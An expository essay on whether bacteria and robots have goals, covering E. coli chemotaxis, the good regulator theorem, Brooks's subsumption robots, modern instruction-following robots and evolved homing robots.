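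Adler's result allows that a cell might represent a place where galactose is plentiful, but Berg describes a 1974 experiment he did with Brown that makes this unlikely. They used an enzyme to produce an attractant evenly throughout the liquid, so that no direction led to more of it. Every run grew longer, whichever way the cell was swimming. This is hard to explain if the cell is heading for a place, but is to be expected if it extends its runs whenever the concentration rises.

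Berg nonetheless suggested calling the signal that sets the odds of a tumble "happiness", and he compared the track of a simulated cell to that of a bloodhound following a scent. The comparison describes the track well, but the goal is one that an observer ascribes to the cell, not something inside it.

### Whether the set point is a goal

The mechanism does contain one target value. When the concentration of attractant changes and then stays at its new level, CheA's activity shifts and then returns to where it was. Biologists call this exact adaptation. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, explained how it could happen without finely tuned amounts of each protein. In their model, CheR adds methyl groups at a steady rate, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. In simplified form, if *m* is the average number of methyl groups on a receptor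 and *a* is the fraction of receptors that are active, then:

change in *m* per second = *r* − *b* × *a*

Here *r* and *b* depend on the amounts of CheR and CheB. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when *a* equals *r*/*b*. If *r* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.3, a third of the receptors are active at rest. When attractant cuts the active fraction to 0.2, CheB removes 0.06 methyl groups a second while CheR still adds 0.1, so methyl groups accumulate and reactivate receptors until a third are active again. The formula doesn't include the concentration of attractant, so the resting level is the same in weak and strong solutions.

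Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), identified this as integral feedback, a basic engineering technique. An integral controller adds up the gap between the actual and desired values over time and corrects in proportion to the total, so it can't settle until the gap is zero. In the bacterium, the methyl groups serve as the running total. Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the idea in living cells by changing the amounts of the proteins. Resting behaviour and adaptation time varied strongly, but the cells still returned just as precisely to whatever their resting level was.

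If a thermostat's setting counts as an explicit goal, so does *r*/*b*, because changing the amounts of the enzymes changes the level to which the circuit returns. But this goal is a level of receptor activity, not food, and a cell can meet it as well in plain water as in sugar solution. Climbing a gradient can even work against it. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a cell's own swimming changes what it senses next, which can hold the sensor away from its resting state.

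The set point is better understood as part of the measuring device. In *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006) suggest viewing exact adaptation as a consequence of how the cell measures change over time. The set point is like the zero on a kitchen scale, which a cook resets after putting down the bowl so that the display shows only what she adds.

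An observer who ascribes a goal to E. coli still has to decide which one. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* (Clark and Grant, 2005) compares the best response for climbing a gradient with the best response for staying near the peak. The two conflict, since cells with the best response for staying near the peak drift down the gradient at first, before concentrating near the top. The response that Segall, Block and Berg measured closely matches a compromise between the two.

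### Whether a good controller must contain a model

One well-known argument implies that this account of *E. coli* must leave something out. In 1970 Roger Conant and the cybernetician Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within bounds. Roughly, they held that a good regulator has to behave like a simplified version of the system it controls in order to anticipate it. They inferred that engineers have no reason to design a regulator without first modelling the system. If they were right, a bacterium that regulates anything well must also be a model of it.

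Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repeat others' objection that the original theorem's proof doesn't establish what its paper's title claims. The proof applies only to regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so others could regulate just as well without being models. Artificial life researchers have also described many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, including simple vehicles whose sensors drive their wheels much as the lamp-following robot's do.

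Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem. Each internal state of their agent determines an action, the environment changes in response, and the resulting sensor reading determines the agent's next state. An observer specifies which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least one starting combination, the pair remains successful forever.

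The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that meet certain conditions. The belief that goes with an internal state is a set of environment states, one of which is supposed to be the true one. It must satisfy the following:

- After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief, the action and the reading leave possible.
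- Every environment state in the belief counts as success, given the agent's own state.
- At least one of the agent's states has a belief that isn't empty.

A thermostat helps explain this. Suppose it switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 22, and the room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one with it off. It succeeds if the room stays between 19 and 25 degrees. Once the cycle is under way, the room is at 20 or 21 degrees at the start of each minute with the heating on, and at 21 or 22 with it off. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. These beliefs also update correctly. When the heating is on and the sensor reads 22, the thermostat switches off, and the new belief includes 22.

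The general proof works in the same way. It starts with a set of successful combinations of agent and environment states that the pair never leaves, and identifies which environment states are paired with each agent state. It adds nothing to the agent's machinery, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge. The observer chooses the boundary between agent and environment, the agent's goal, and how to interpret the agent as pursuing that goal. Different choices produce different beliefs, although the system's behaviour limits which choices work. Enactivists, who hold that metabolism gives organisms goals of their own, might use survival to determine what counts as success.

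The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one, unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They leave open how to measure where other systems fall between the two. This question matters more to the dispute about goals than the theorem itself, because the theorem applies to every kind of good regulator. They also see a connection to research on world models in trained agents.

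The theorem settles very little about *E. coli*. It covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to include chance is not straightforward. A bacterium tumbles at random and may swim away from food many times in a row, so it is not guaranteed to stay near any. Even if the theorem applied, the most natural belief to attribute to the bacterium's methyl groups would be about the concentration over the last few seconds. That belief is arguably a very small model of the bacterium's surroundings, but it does not represent an outcome, which enters only through the observer's definition of success.

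### How much information the cell uses

Attractant molecules arrive at the cell at random, so even a perfect sensor would need time to distinguish a real rise in concentration from chance. Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell calculated the resulting limit in 1977 and argued that bacteria come close to it. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that *E. coli* falls far short of it. They calculated how much a perfect molecule counter could learn about whether the concentration was rising, and used fluorescent proteins to measure CheA's responses and fluctuations in single cells. In shallow gradients, the cells captured only about 1% of the available information, because noise in their own signalling obscured the rest. The figure rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, where even a poor sensor can do fairly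 well.

In a gradient about a centimetre long, a typical cell acquires about 0.01 bits of information a second, or one yes-or-no answer every 100 seconds. It makes about 90 runs in that time.

*E. coli* makes good use of the little information it gets. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) reported that cells climb chemical gradients at about 66% of the highest speed their information allows. That maximum speed grows with the square root of the information, so a hundred times more information would raise it at most tenfold. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) reports that, in simulations, an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule climbed only a few times faster than a normal one.

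Natural selection may never have favoured a more accurate sensor. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that the extra accuracy might take more energy than it is worth, or interfere with other tasks such as staying at a concentration peak. In laboratory strains, a crude sensor may be enough because researchers have selected them for migrating in groups, and group migration creates very steep gradients.

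In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres argues that the cell's way of moving also protects it from noise. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but in a shallow gradient these errors cancel out on average if they are independent. The ideal cell could still be faster, because a cleaner signal would let it respond more strongly. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* has larger, slower cells, which are thought to compare concentrations across their bodies and estimate which way the gradient points. When noise spoils that estimate, the cell sets off in the wrong direction, an error *E. coli* avoids because it makes no such estimate.

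## Brooks's robots and the case against stored goals

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, began building robots that, like *E. coli*, reacted to current sensor readings. He rejected the approach used in machines such as Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1969 and 1972. An operator typed a goal on a teletype. A computer then analysed camera images, updated a description of the rooms in symbolic logic, and planned a sequence of actions for the robot. According to Brooks, this worked only because the rooms were bare except for large painted blocks and wedges, and dark baseboards marked the edges of the floor. Later robots that used the same approach could take five minutes or more to sense, model, plan and act once, and objects could move in the meantime.

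In these designs, information passed along a chain from perception to modelling to planning to movement, and the robot did nothing until every link worked. Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. He built a complete robot that could only avoid things, tested it thoroughly, and then added abilities on top without altering what was there. He called this the subsumption architecture.

### Allen's three layers

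Brooks (1986) described Allen, the first robot to use the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*. The robot was about 43 centimetres across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes.

Allen's lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything. It treated every object as repelling the robot with a force that weakened with the square of the distance, and the sum of these forces set the direction it moved. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something appeared dead ahead. With only this layer running, Allen sat in an open space until somebody came near, and two people together could herd it through a doorway. The second layer made it wander by choosing a random heading every ten seconds or so. The third made it explore. Brooks meant this layer to find open corridors with a pair of cameras, but the vision software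 wasn't ready, so a sonar routine usually picked the most distant point in the room to head for.

Each layer is a set of small modules, and each module is a finite state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. None of Allen's modules needed more than sixteen states. The modules shared no memory, and none was in overall charge. Fixed wires carried messages between them, and a new message overwrote the last one even if the receiving module had not yet used it.

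A higher layer can suppress a lower module's input, replacing the message it would otherwise have received, or inhibit the module's output, blocking it for a set time. The lower layer keeps running, so it takes over again as soon as the higher one stops sending messages. Allen's wandering layer suppressed the command to flee but did not interfere with the stopping reflex.

Suppose Allen is crossing a room towards the far corner when a woman steps in front of it:

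1. The sonar registers something close ahead, and the reflex halts the motors.
2. Counters on the wheels report how far the robot has come. The third layer works out what remains of the journey and sends a heading for it to the second layer.
3. The second layer adds the woman's push to that heading.
4. The robot turns to the resulting direction and sets off, and the calculation repeats after each move.

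Suppose the pull of the corner has a strength of 4 and the woman's push has a strength of 1 at one metre. If she stands one metre away, 45 degrees to the left, the robot veers 12 degrees to the right. At half a metre her push is four times as strong, and the robot veers 67.5 degrees without any module planning the detour.

When people walked in front of the real robot, Allen, it turned aside but still reached the place it had first chosen, sometimes by squeezing between obstacles. When a sonar error put the destination behind a wall, Allen drove forward until the pull towards the destination and the push away from the wall nearly cancelled, then got stuck there. After a few seconds without movement, another module started searching for a new destination.

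### How Herbert collected soda cans

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans off their desks. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, a report by Brooks's student Jonathan Connell, describes how more than 40 separate behaviours ran on the robot's 24 small processors.

These behaviours coordinated largely through the robot's surroundings. Brooks (1990) explains in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that a laser system drove Herbert until its arm faced a can, but sent the arm no message that a can was there. Other modules monitored the wheels and started the arm once the wheels stopped turning.

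*A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes what the arm did next. The hand moved up and out, came down until switches on its fingertips touched a surface, and then hopped along the surface. Two infrared beams crossed about five centimetres in front of the hand. The hand moved forward if either beam had recently detected something, and straight up if something lay where the beams crossed. Together, these two rules moved the hand up over the top of a can and then forward, so that the can passed between the fingers. When the can broke another beam there, the fingers closed.

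Another module froze the hand whenever that last beam changed, to give the slow fingers time to close. Connell had also written a module that pulled the arm in if it stopped moving away from its parking position, because a stationary arm was probably stuck. Freezing the hand to grip a can also triggered this module, which brought the can back to the robot. Connell therefore never had to write a behaviour for retrieving cans.

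This made Herbert opportunistic. If somebody handed it a can, it would grip the can and pull in its arm, even though none of the earlier steps had happened. But the fingers closed on anything that broke the beam. If they caught a person's hand, the person could shake it to make them let go, because the upward force on the robot's wrist was the same signal that normally showed a can had reached the table. Nothing in the arm represented a can or a clear desk.

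### What Brooks claimed

Brooks accepted "representations which are partial models of the world", but rejected the symbolic schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals within the machine. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes this position from *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), where Brooks was correcting the impression that he rejected internal representation altogether. He still has that reputation, partly because he called his best-known essay "Intelligence without Representation" (1991).

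According to the 1991 essay, each layer has an implicit purpose instead of a stored goal. Allen's lowest layer has the purpose of avoiding collisions in the sense that this is what it does. No process selects the most suitable goal from a list. The robot is only a collection of competing behaviours, and an observer who sees a single agent deciding what to do is attributing to it a central control that it doesn't have.

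Squirt was a robot that weighed about 50 grams. In the light, it moved in a spiral until it reached a dark spot, and stopped. If its microphones picked up a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it drove towards the source of the noise and then looked for darkness again. Brooks describes the result as a bug that hides near the centre of the action. Neither rule refers to people, but an observer would naturally say that Squirt was trying to stay near them.

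Brooks's first principle in 1986 was that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment. He took it from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) described an ant making its way home across a beach. The ant's path is irregular, but the complexity comes from the ridges and pebbles, not the ant. Simon wrote that the ant had a general sense of where its home lay but could not foresee the obstacles. People who cite the ant as evidence against stored goals tend to leave out this sense of direction. The example supports Brooks's case against plans and detailed maps but, if anything, weakens his case against stored goals.

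Similar work at the time also dealt more with plans than with goals. Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, argued that most of daily life is routine activity and needs little planning. Their program Pengi played a video game with a network of logic gates and up to six visual markers. A marker might follow whichever opponent was nearest when the program placed it, so Pengi described things by their relation to what it was doing, rather than giving each opponent a name and a record. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), compared a plan to the route a canoeist works out before running a set of rapids. Once in the water, the canoeist still wants to reach the bottom, but she responds to the currents with skill, and the plan helps by putting her in a good position to do so.

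### When order counts as a goal

If observers can read control into a robot's behaviour, they can also read in a goal that nobody intended. In 1996 Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst described small robots that drove around an arena scattered with cubes. The robots' only rule was to avoid obstacles by turning left when the right sensor detected something and right when the left one did. After a while, most of the cubes stood in a few heaps, and visitors would naturally conclude that the robots were tidying up.

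The robots formed heaps because their sensors pointed outwards and left a gap in the middle. A robot that met a cube head-on did not detect it, so it kept driving and pushed the cube along. When a sensor detected a second cube off to one side, the robot turned away and left the first cube beside the second. Larger heaps were easier to detect from the side and so collected more cubes. With a sensor in the middle, the robots would have turned away from every cube and moved none.

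This is an awkward case for a behavioural definition of goals. Heaps form from many starting arrangements, and if someone scatters the cubes, the robots will heap them up again, using their own power, unlike the marble in a bowl. But the robots get no signal that more heaping is needed when the cubes are scattered, and they carry on in the same way after the heaps are complete. They adjust only to the obstacle beside them. It therefore seems better to say that they avoid collisions and that the heaps are a side effect. *E. coli*, by contrast, measures the same concentration that it climbs.

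The robots' history could change part of this verdict. Suppose an engineer wants a tidy floor, tries sensors in twenty positions and keeps the arrangement that makes the best heaps. Heaping is then the selection criterion, and it explains why the robots have a gap between their sensors. An identical robot whose sensors someone had put there by mistake would make the same heaps without that history, and neither robot would contain a representation of a heap.

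### Goals in the wiring

An obvious objection to Brooks is that he only moved the goals from the robot to its designer, who decided that avoiding a wall should override moving towards the far corner. Brooks gave the example of a robot inspecting a railway track, which has to get off the track without falling over when a train is coming. A suitable set of layers could do this, but only because the designer had anticipated that trains would come.

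The objection is right about where the behaviour comes from, but a designer's purpose is not automatically a state of the machine, just as the sloping floor in the first section contains no picture of the charger. The more important limitation is that fixed wiring covers only the conflicts its designer foresaw. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, compares such a robot to a hungry person at an open refrigerator, acting on the strongest urge. He doubts that this can work for a creature with many desires. Offered a miserable breakfast now or a voucher for a five-course lunch, he would take the voucher, even though hunger is his main concern in both cases. Taste, comfort and diet also affect the decision, and their importance varies with the alternatives. A designer could wire in a rule for vouchers, but would need another rule for the next case.

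A second problem for Brooks is that Allen had at least one stored goal. A module in its third layer received what Brooks called "a goal specification", which gave an angle to turn and a distance to travel. The module compared this with the robot's actual movements and sent out headings until the difference was small. In a simulation, Brooks supplied two corridors directly instead of having the robot search for them. The simulated robot followed each in turn, went round a square obstacle, and then wandered aimlessly because it had no further goals. This amounts to an intervention test, which Allen passes because a different angle and distance would have taken it elsewhere with the same wiring.

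The module stored its goal only as a distance and direction ("five metres, slightly to the left"), not as a place ("the far corner"). It measured progress by counting turns of the wheels, so if the wheels slipped, it would register success in the wrong place.

Brooks acknowledged in 1991 that Allen's top layer selected a goal and headed for it, but he thought this needed no explicit representation because the layer used the same kind of modules and messages as the reflexes below it. He evidently meant something more demanding by "explicit" than a number in a register. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, notes that Allen had no model of the world for planning or reasoning, but that the states of its logic gates depended on the world and could be said to represent it. Kirsh similarly observes that the wires in Brooks's robots carried signals that varied with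 edges and other features of the surroundings. If that counts as representation, Brooks accepted representations too. Allen had an explicit goal by the standard that gives a thermostat one, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology.

### Things the sensors cannot reach

Kirsh's main objection is that there are things such robots could never do. According to him, Brooks and his colleagues suggest that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he grants that much of it doesn't. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a matching corner, try a piece, and see from the gap what is wrong with it. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the person doesn't need to think ahead. Kirsh calls such activity "situation-determined". It works when the surroundings provide enough cues that the agent can sense and a locally sensible move doesn't lead to disaster later.

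Making tea for guests is different because the agent needs an internal representation of something its sensors are not registering. Sight and touch can guide the pouring and stirring, but the number of cups depends on people who may still be in another room. Kirsh's other examples of this include guarding against dangers out of sight, predicting what another person will do, and following advice. Someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect a figure on crutches and recognise him from further away.

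One reply is that the agent can store the information outside itself. The host could put out a cup each time a guest accepts. Kirsh considers a version of this, in which travellers leave markers along a trail, and answers that many environments don't allow it. He also concedes that a network of finite state machines can encode simple expectations, because each machine has a state, but he claims that such networks will fail when the future branches in many ways. He offers no experiment, and he admits that people had only intuition to judge how much of life leaves time for recalling and using memories. But his argument only requires that some ordinary purposes involve absent things, and the examples show this.

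Brooks's own laboratory built a robot for one such task. Toto had twelve sonars, a compass and a small panel of buttons for choosing a destination. Mataric's *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* describes its three layers, one that followed walls, one that detected landmarks and one that learned a map. Whenever Toto found a new landmark, such as a corridor or a stretch of wall, an unused group of modules came to represent it and linked to the groups representing neighbouring landmarks.

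Pressing a button activated the destination's modules. They signalled to their neighbours, which passed the signal on until it reached the modules for Toto's location. Roughly speaking, Toto then set off towards the neighbour on the shortest route, and did the same at the next landmark. If something blocked the way, it updated the map and tried another route. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office.

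Toto could therefore set out for a place its sonars could not detect, and pressing another button sent it somewhere else. An identifiable part of the robot represented the destination and steered it there. Brooks stressed that Toto had no central map and that no module ever held the whole route. That is a good argument against Shakey's kind of planner, and it shows how little machinery a map requires, but Toto still had an explicit goal. It is the clearest evidence that one can keep Brooks's architecture and give up his ban on explicit goals.

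Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, questions the need for a body. It argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents, and that experiments with software agents take less money, effort and specialist skill. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), Etzioni and Daniel Weld described an agent whose user stated a goal and left the program to work out how to achieve it, using file searches, email and other commands. The agent had to check the results of its actions and change course when they failed, much as Brooks's robot Allen did. It was therefore situated, but it also had an explicit goal and a planner. So an argument for situatedness is not in itself an argument against stored goals, although Brooks often presents the two together.

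Etzioni's argument is weaker on what bodies contribute. A file search has nothing equivalent to the gap between the cube-pushing robots' sensors or the shape of Herbert's hand. Researchers who work only with software may never notice how much of a task physical features like these can handle.

### Robots that take instructions

Leading robots of 2025 and 2026 combine goals given in ordinary language with fast controllers that were trained rather than wired by hand. In February 2025 the American company Figure described Helix, a system for its humanoid robots. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, receives camera images and a person's instruction. It outputs a list of numbers summarising the scene and the task seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network combines the latest list with new camera images and sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a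 second. Helix 02, from January 2026, added a third network for balance and coordination, which runs 1,000 times a second and replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, still uses words to connect its levels. One model plans the task and passes on one step at a time, and a second turns each step into movement. If someone asks the robot to sort rubbish by the local rules, the planning model can look up the rules online. No sensor on the robot could detect them, so this is close to Kirsh's example of taking advice.

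These systems support much of what Brooks said about speed. Their hands can move before a planner has finished a symbolic model of the room, and the fastest networks respond to fresh sensor readings. But the designs differ from subsumption in how their layers depend on each other. Without its third layer, Allen was still a complete robot that wandered, whereas Helix's fast network takes the slow network's output as an input and was trained with it.

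Robots that plan with a vision-language model have the structure that Brooks warned against. By 1991 several groups were putting a symbolic planner on top of a reactive system. Brooks objected that this improved performance only slightly and postponed the limits of the reasoning only a little. This was a fair criticism of planners that depended on hand-written descriptions of the world. A vision-language model works directly from camera images and can handle objects that no programmer listed, so his objection is much weaker against it.

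The modern designs go against Brooks on goals. The instruction is an identifiable input, and replacing "put the cup in the sink" with "put the cup on the shelf" is meant to send the same arm to a different place. Engineers have a practical reason to build robots this way, since customers want one machine that can do many jobs, including jobs nobody had thought of when it was built. A robot that only had to collect soda cans could still do without the instruction, as Herbert did.

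## The evolved robot that returned to its charger

Engineers wired the behaviour of Brooks's robots by hand, but selection can also shape a robot's behaviour, as it shaped *E. coli*'s. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada describe a robot that evolved to return to its battery charger even though the formula they used to score it did not include the charger. They ran the evolution entirely on a physical robot at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne over ten days, entering the room only to replace blown light bulbs.

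### The arena and the robot

The robot, a Khepera, was a disc 55 millimetres across that weighed 70 grams. It had two wheels and eight infrared sensors, which detected objects up to four or five centimetres away. It also had two sensors for ambient light, one for the brightness of the floor and one for its battery charge. The walled arena was 40 by 45 centimetres, and the only light in the room came from a small tower of lamps over one corner. Black paint on the floor of that corner marked the charger, and the battery refilled as soon as the robot drove onto it.

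The battery was simulated because a real one lasted 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge. With a real battery, the experiment would have taken about six years. The simulated battery ran out after 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and the robot's life then ended. Robots that recharged could live longer, up to 150 steps.

A small neural network controlled the wheels. Its twelve inputs, one per sensor, fed five hidden units, which set the speed of each wheel. The hidden units also received their own activity from the previous step, so the same sensor readings could lead to different movements depending on what had just happened. The network's 102 numerical settings formed the robot's genome and stayed fixed throughout the robot's life.

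The first generation consisted of 100 random genomes, and the same robot tried out each in turn. Genomes with higher scores left more copies in the next generation. The computer then swapped stretches of numbers between some of the copies and added small random amounts to others. This cycle ran for 240 generations.

### Why returning to the charger paid

At each step, the robot earned:

score = *V* × (1 − *i*)

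*V* is the average speed of the wheels and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot therefore scored most by turning its wheels fast, far from any wall. It scored nothing while it was on the black paint. When the robot's life ended, the computer added up its points and divided the total by 150, however long the robot had lived.

Suppose a robot scores 0.5 per step. If it never recharges, it runs out of power after 50 steps, and its overall score is 0.5 × 50/150, or 0.17. If it recharges in time, runs for all 150 steps and spends ten of them on the charger, its overall score is 0.5 × 140/150, or 0.47. A robot could also score well per step by spinning on the spot in the middle of the arena, but without recharging, even a perfect 1 at every step would give an overall score of only 50/150, or 0.33.

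The charger was therefore missing from the formula, but it was still part of the overall selection criterion, because Floreano and Mondada had made a robot's total depend on how long it lived, and its life depend on the charger. They had also put a lamp over the charger and given the robot a battery sensor. They left selection to determine whether the robot used the charger, how it got there and when it went.

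### What the robot did and what was inside it

The best robot of the last generation spent most of its life crossing the arena at nearly full speed and turning at the walls. It returned to the charger when about a tenth of its charge was left, enough for five more steps, and drove off again as soon as it turned round. Floreano and Mondada also started it from four places equally far from the charger. It avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was nearly empty. When they switched the lamps off, it crossed the arena much as before but spent its last 18 steps driving in circles, probably searching for the light.

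One hidden unit seemed to track both the battery and the robot's position. While the robot moved freely, the unit's activity stayed low until the battery ran down, then rose until the robot reached the charger. Floreano and Mondada also placed the robot at regular intervals across the arena and recorded the unit's activity at each point. The resulting contour map was oriented towards the charger when the robot faced away from the light and had a different pattern when it faced the light. They concluded that the robot had developed an internal representation of its surroundings. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, compared the unit to the place cells in a rat's brain, which fire when the rat is in a particular place.

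The map is weaker evidence of a stored plan than it looks. To draw it, Floreano and Mondada held the signals from the previous step at an average value, so the unit's activity depended only on the current sensor readings. In a dark room with one lamp, light readings change gradually with position and heading, so almost any unit that receives them would probably show a rough map. Three of the other four hidden units also had maps, though less precise ones. The network evidently used light readings to reach the charger, but it may not have stored anything like a plan of the arena.

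The first section suggested moving the lamp away from the charger to find out which one a docking robot is seeking. Floreano reports this test on the evolved robot in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*. When he moved the lamp to another corner and left the black paint in place, the robot drove to the lamp and stayed near it until its battery ran out. Its loops there were wider than usual, and Floreano thought it was probably looking for the black floor. In another test, he left the lamp in place but disabled the charger. The robot stayed on the paint until it ran out of energy.

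The evolved robot therefore resembles the lamp-follower, in which a low battery switches on a circuit that steers towards light. It was more sophisticated, since it also responded to the floor and timed its return well. But Floreano and Mondada only recorded the hidden unit's activity, without altering it to see how the behaviour changed. They called finding the charger and returning on time "sub-goals created by the agent itself". It seems more accurate to say that selection created them, since no robot's network changed during its life.

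### Other robots with the same task

Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment from new random genomes and got similar performance in 150 generations. But the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly when the arena had small obstacles from the start. Adding the obstacles only after the robots could find the charger helped a little, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robots could reach it from very few starting positions.

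The same score can also produce a robot that ignores the light. In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth evolved simulated Kheperas with the same formula. When he added a lot of random error to their sensors and movements, they used the light to find the charger and circled when he removed it, like the original robot. With almost no added error, they drove in straight lines and turned at the walls, a route that regularly crossed the charger because the arena was so predictable. Both kinds scored equally well and took similar paths in the normal arena, but removing the light made little difference to the second kind. When Seth removed the walls instead, a robot of the second kind reached the charger only once in a series of trials, while one that used the light did considerably better.

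In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) made the simulated task harder. The charger's position changed from trial to trial, the robot could not detect it from the floor, and a full recharge took 100 steps. Most of the robots whose networks directly controlled the motors just stayed near the charger and entered it at random. None of the robots could reach the charger when a new obstacle stood in the way, but robots that evolved with obstacles did nearly as well as those that evolved without them.

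In a simpler task, Godzik and colleagues rewarded robots for moving fast and straight, and ended a trial if they hit anything. In half the runs with one type of controller, the robots earned top scores without going anywhere. They switched between full speed forwards and full speed backwards at every step, which was possible because the simulated robots had no inertia.

### Evolution without a fitness function

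Floreano and Mondada suggested dropping the formula and copying whichever robots lived longest. Later researchers also removed the central computer that decided which genomes to keep. In embodied evolution, robots exchange genomes with one another as they operate. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, point out that a robot's behaviour directly affects its chances of reproducing by determining which other robots it meets. Some of these systems still score robots on a task, but others do not.

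*Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2010) introduced mEDEA, an algorithm of the second kind. Each robot runs one genome and continuously broadcasts it to any robot nearby. After a fixed time, it deletes this genome, picks one at random from those it has received, alters it slightly and runs it. If it has received none, it stands still until another robot passes. No robot compares genomes or measures its own performance, but a genome can last only if the robots running it meet others.

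Bredeche and Montanier simulated 100 robots for 75 generations in which they needed no food, and then made them collect food to keep moving. The number of active robots fell sharply, then recovered as genomes that led robots to food spread through the population. In three of the 100 runs, the population died out. On average, the robots collected only about as much energy as they used, perhaps because collecting more would have left less time for meeting other robots.

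A second experiment separated what the robots approached from what selection favoured. In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues gave simulated robots the direction and distance of an object they called a sun. It provided no energy or other direct benefit, and every 50 generations it moved to the opposite side of the arena. The robots eventually gathered at the sun in 59% of the runs examined, gathered on the side away from it in 8%, and died out in 20%. In runs with 50 or more robots, they gathered at the sun 85% of the time. The sun was useful only as a meeting place where genomes could spread, though an observer would naturally say that the robots wanted to be near it. Trials with up to 20 real robots produced the same behaviour, but less reliably.

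Recent simulations are much larger. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, ran populations of over 60,000 agents on maps with more than a million cells. The agents need water, energy and a material called biomass, and an agent that has gathered enough can produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network. On a map with sea along one side, agents without a compass wandered inland, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. In one typical run, this left the sea without food, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. Agents with a compass evolved to travel inland for food and return to the water, and did so in every run on maps of this kind at least 256 cells wide.

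The networks have no memory, so although these trips look planned, an agent cannot set out with a plan and follow it. At each step it can respond only to its current readings, which include its compass direction and the supplies it is carrying. Agents with vision also evolved to move less and eat more. They attacked other agents relatively rarely, and about three quarters of their attacks were fatal.

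Selection continues without a fitness function, because the rules of the simulated world determine which agents reproduce, and a designer wrote those rules. The program in *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), for example, has no overall score but still selects survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resources and stability. Evolution kept producing lasting changes in seven of twelve runs, but in all seven the agents' complexity stopped rising. Populations can clearly evolve useful behaviour without a fitness function, but it is much less clear that they will keep evolving more complex behaviour.

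### Fitness and what organisms pursue

Animals also pursue things other than what selection favours. Natural selection keeps genes that lead to more copies of themselves, but no animal can sense how many descendants a choice will bring, and the result comes too late to guide the choice anyway. A child can taste sugar within a second, but its effect on how many grandchildren she has takes decades to appear. Selection could therefore shape what animals pursue only through things that bodies can detect and that went along with reproduction in the past, such as food, warmth and status.

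The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made this point by saying that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. The difference becomes visible when conditions change. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives two examples. A taste for sweet food helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition but now makes people overweight, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. The mutant bacteria that swam towards galactose they could not use as food are a simpler example.

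Some simulations include both levels explicitly. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), each agent inherits a set of numbers that determine how rewarding it finds food, its own movements and what it senses around it. Its network starts out random, and during its life it learns to maximise this reward. Energy, age and chance determine when it dies. An agent can therefore learn to pursue food because it inherited a reward for eating. Selection changes the reward across generations, but the agent never learns to pursue fitness itself.

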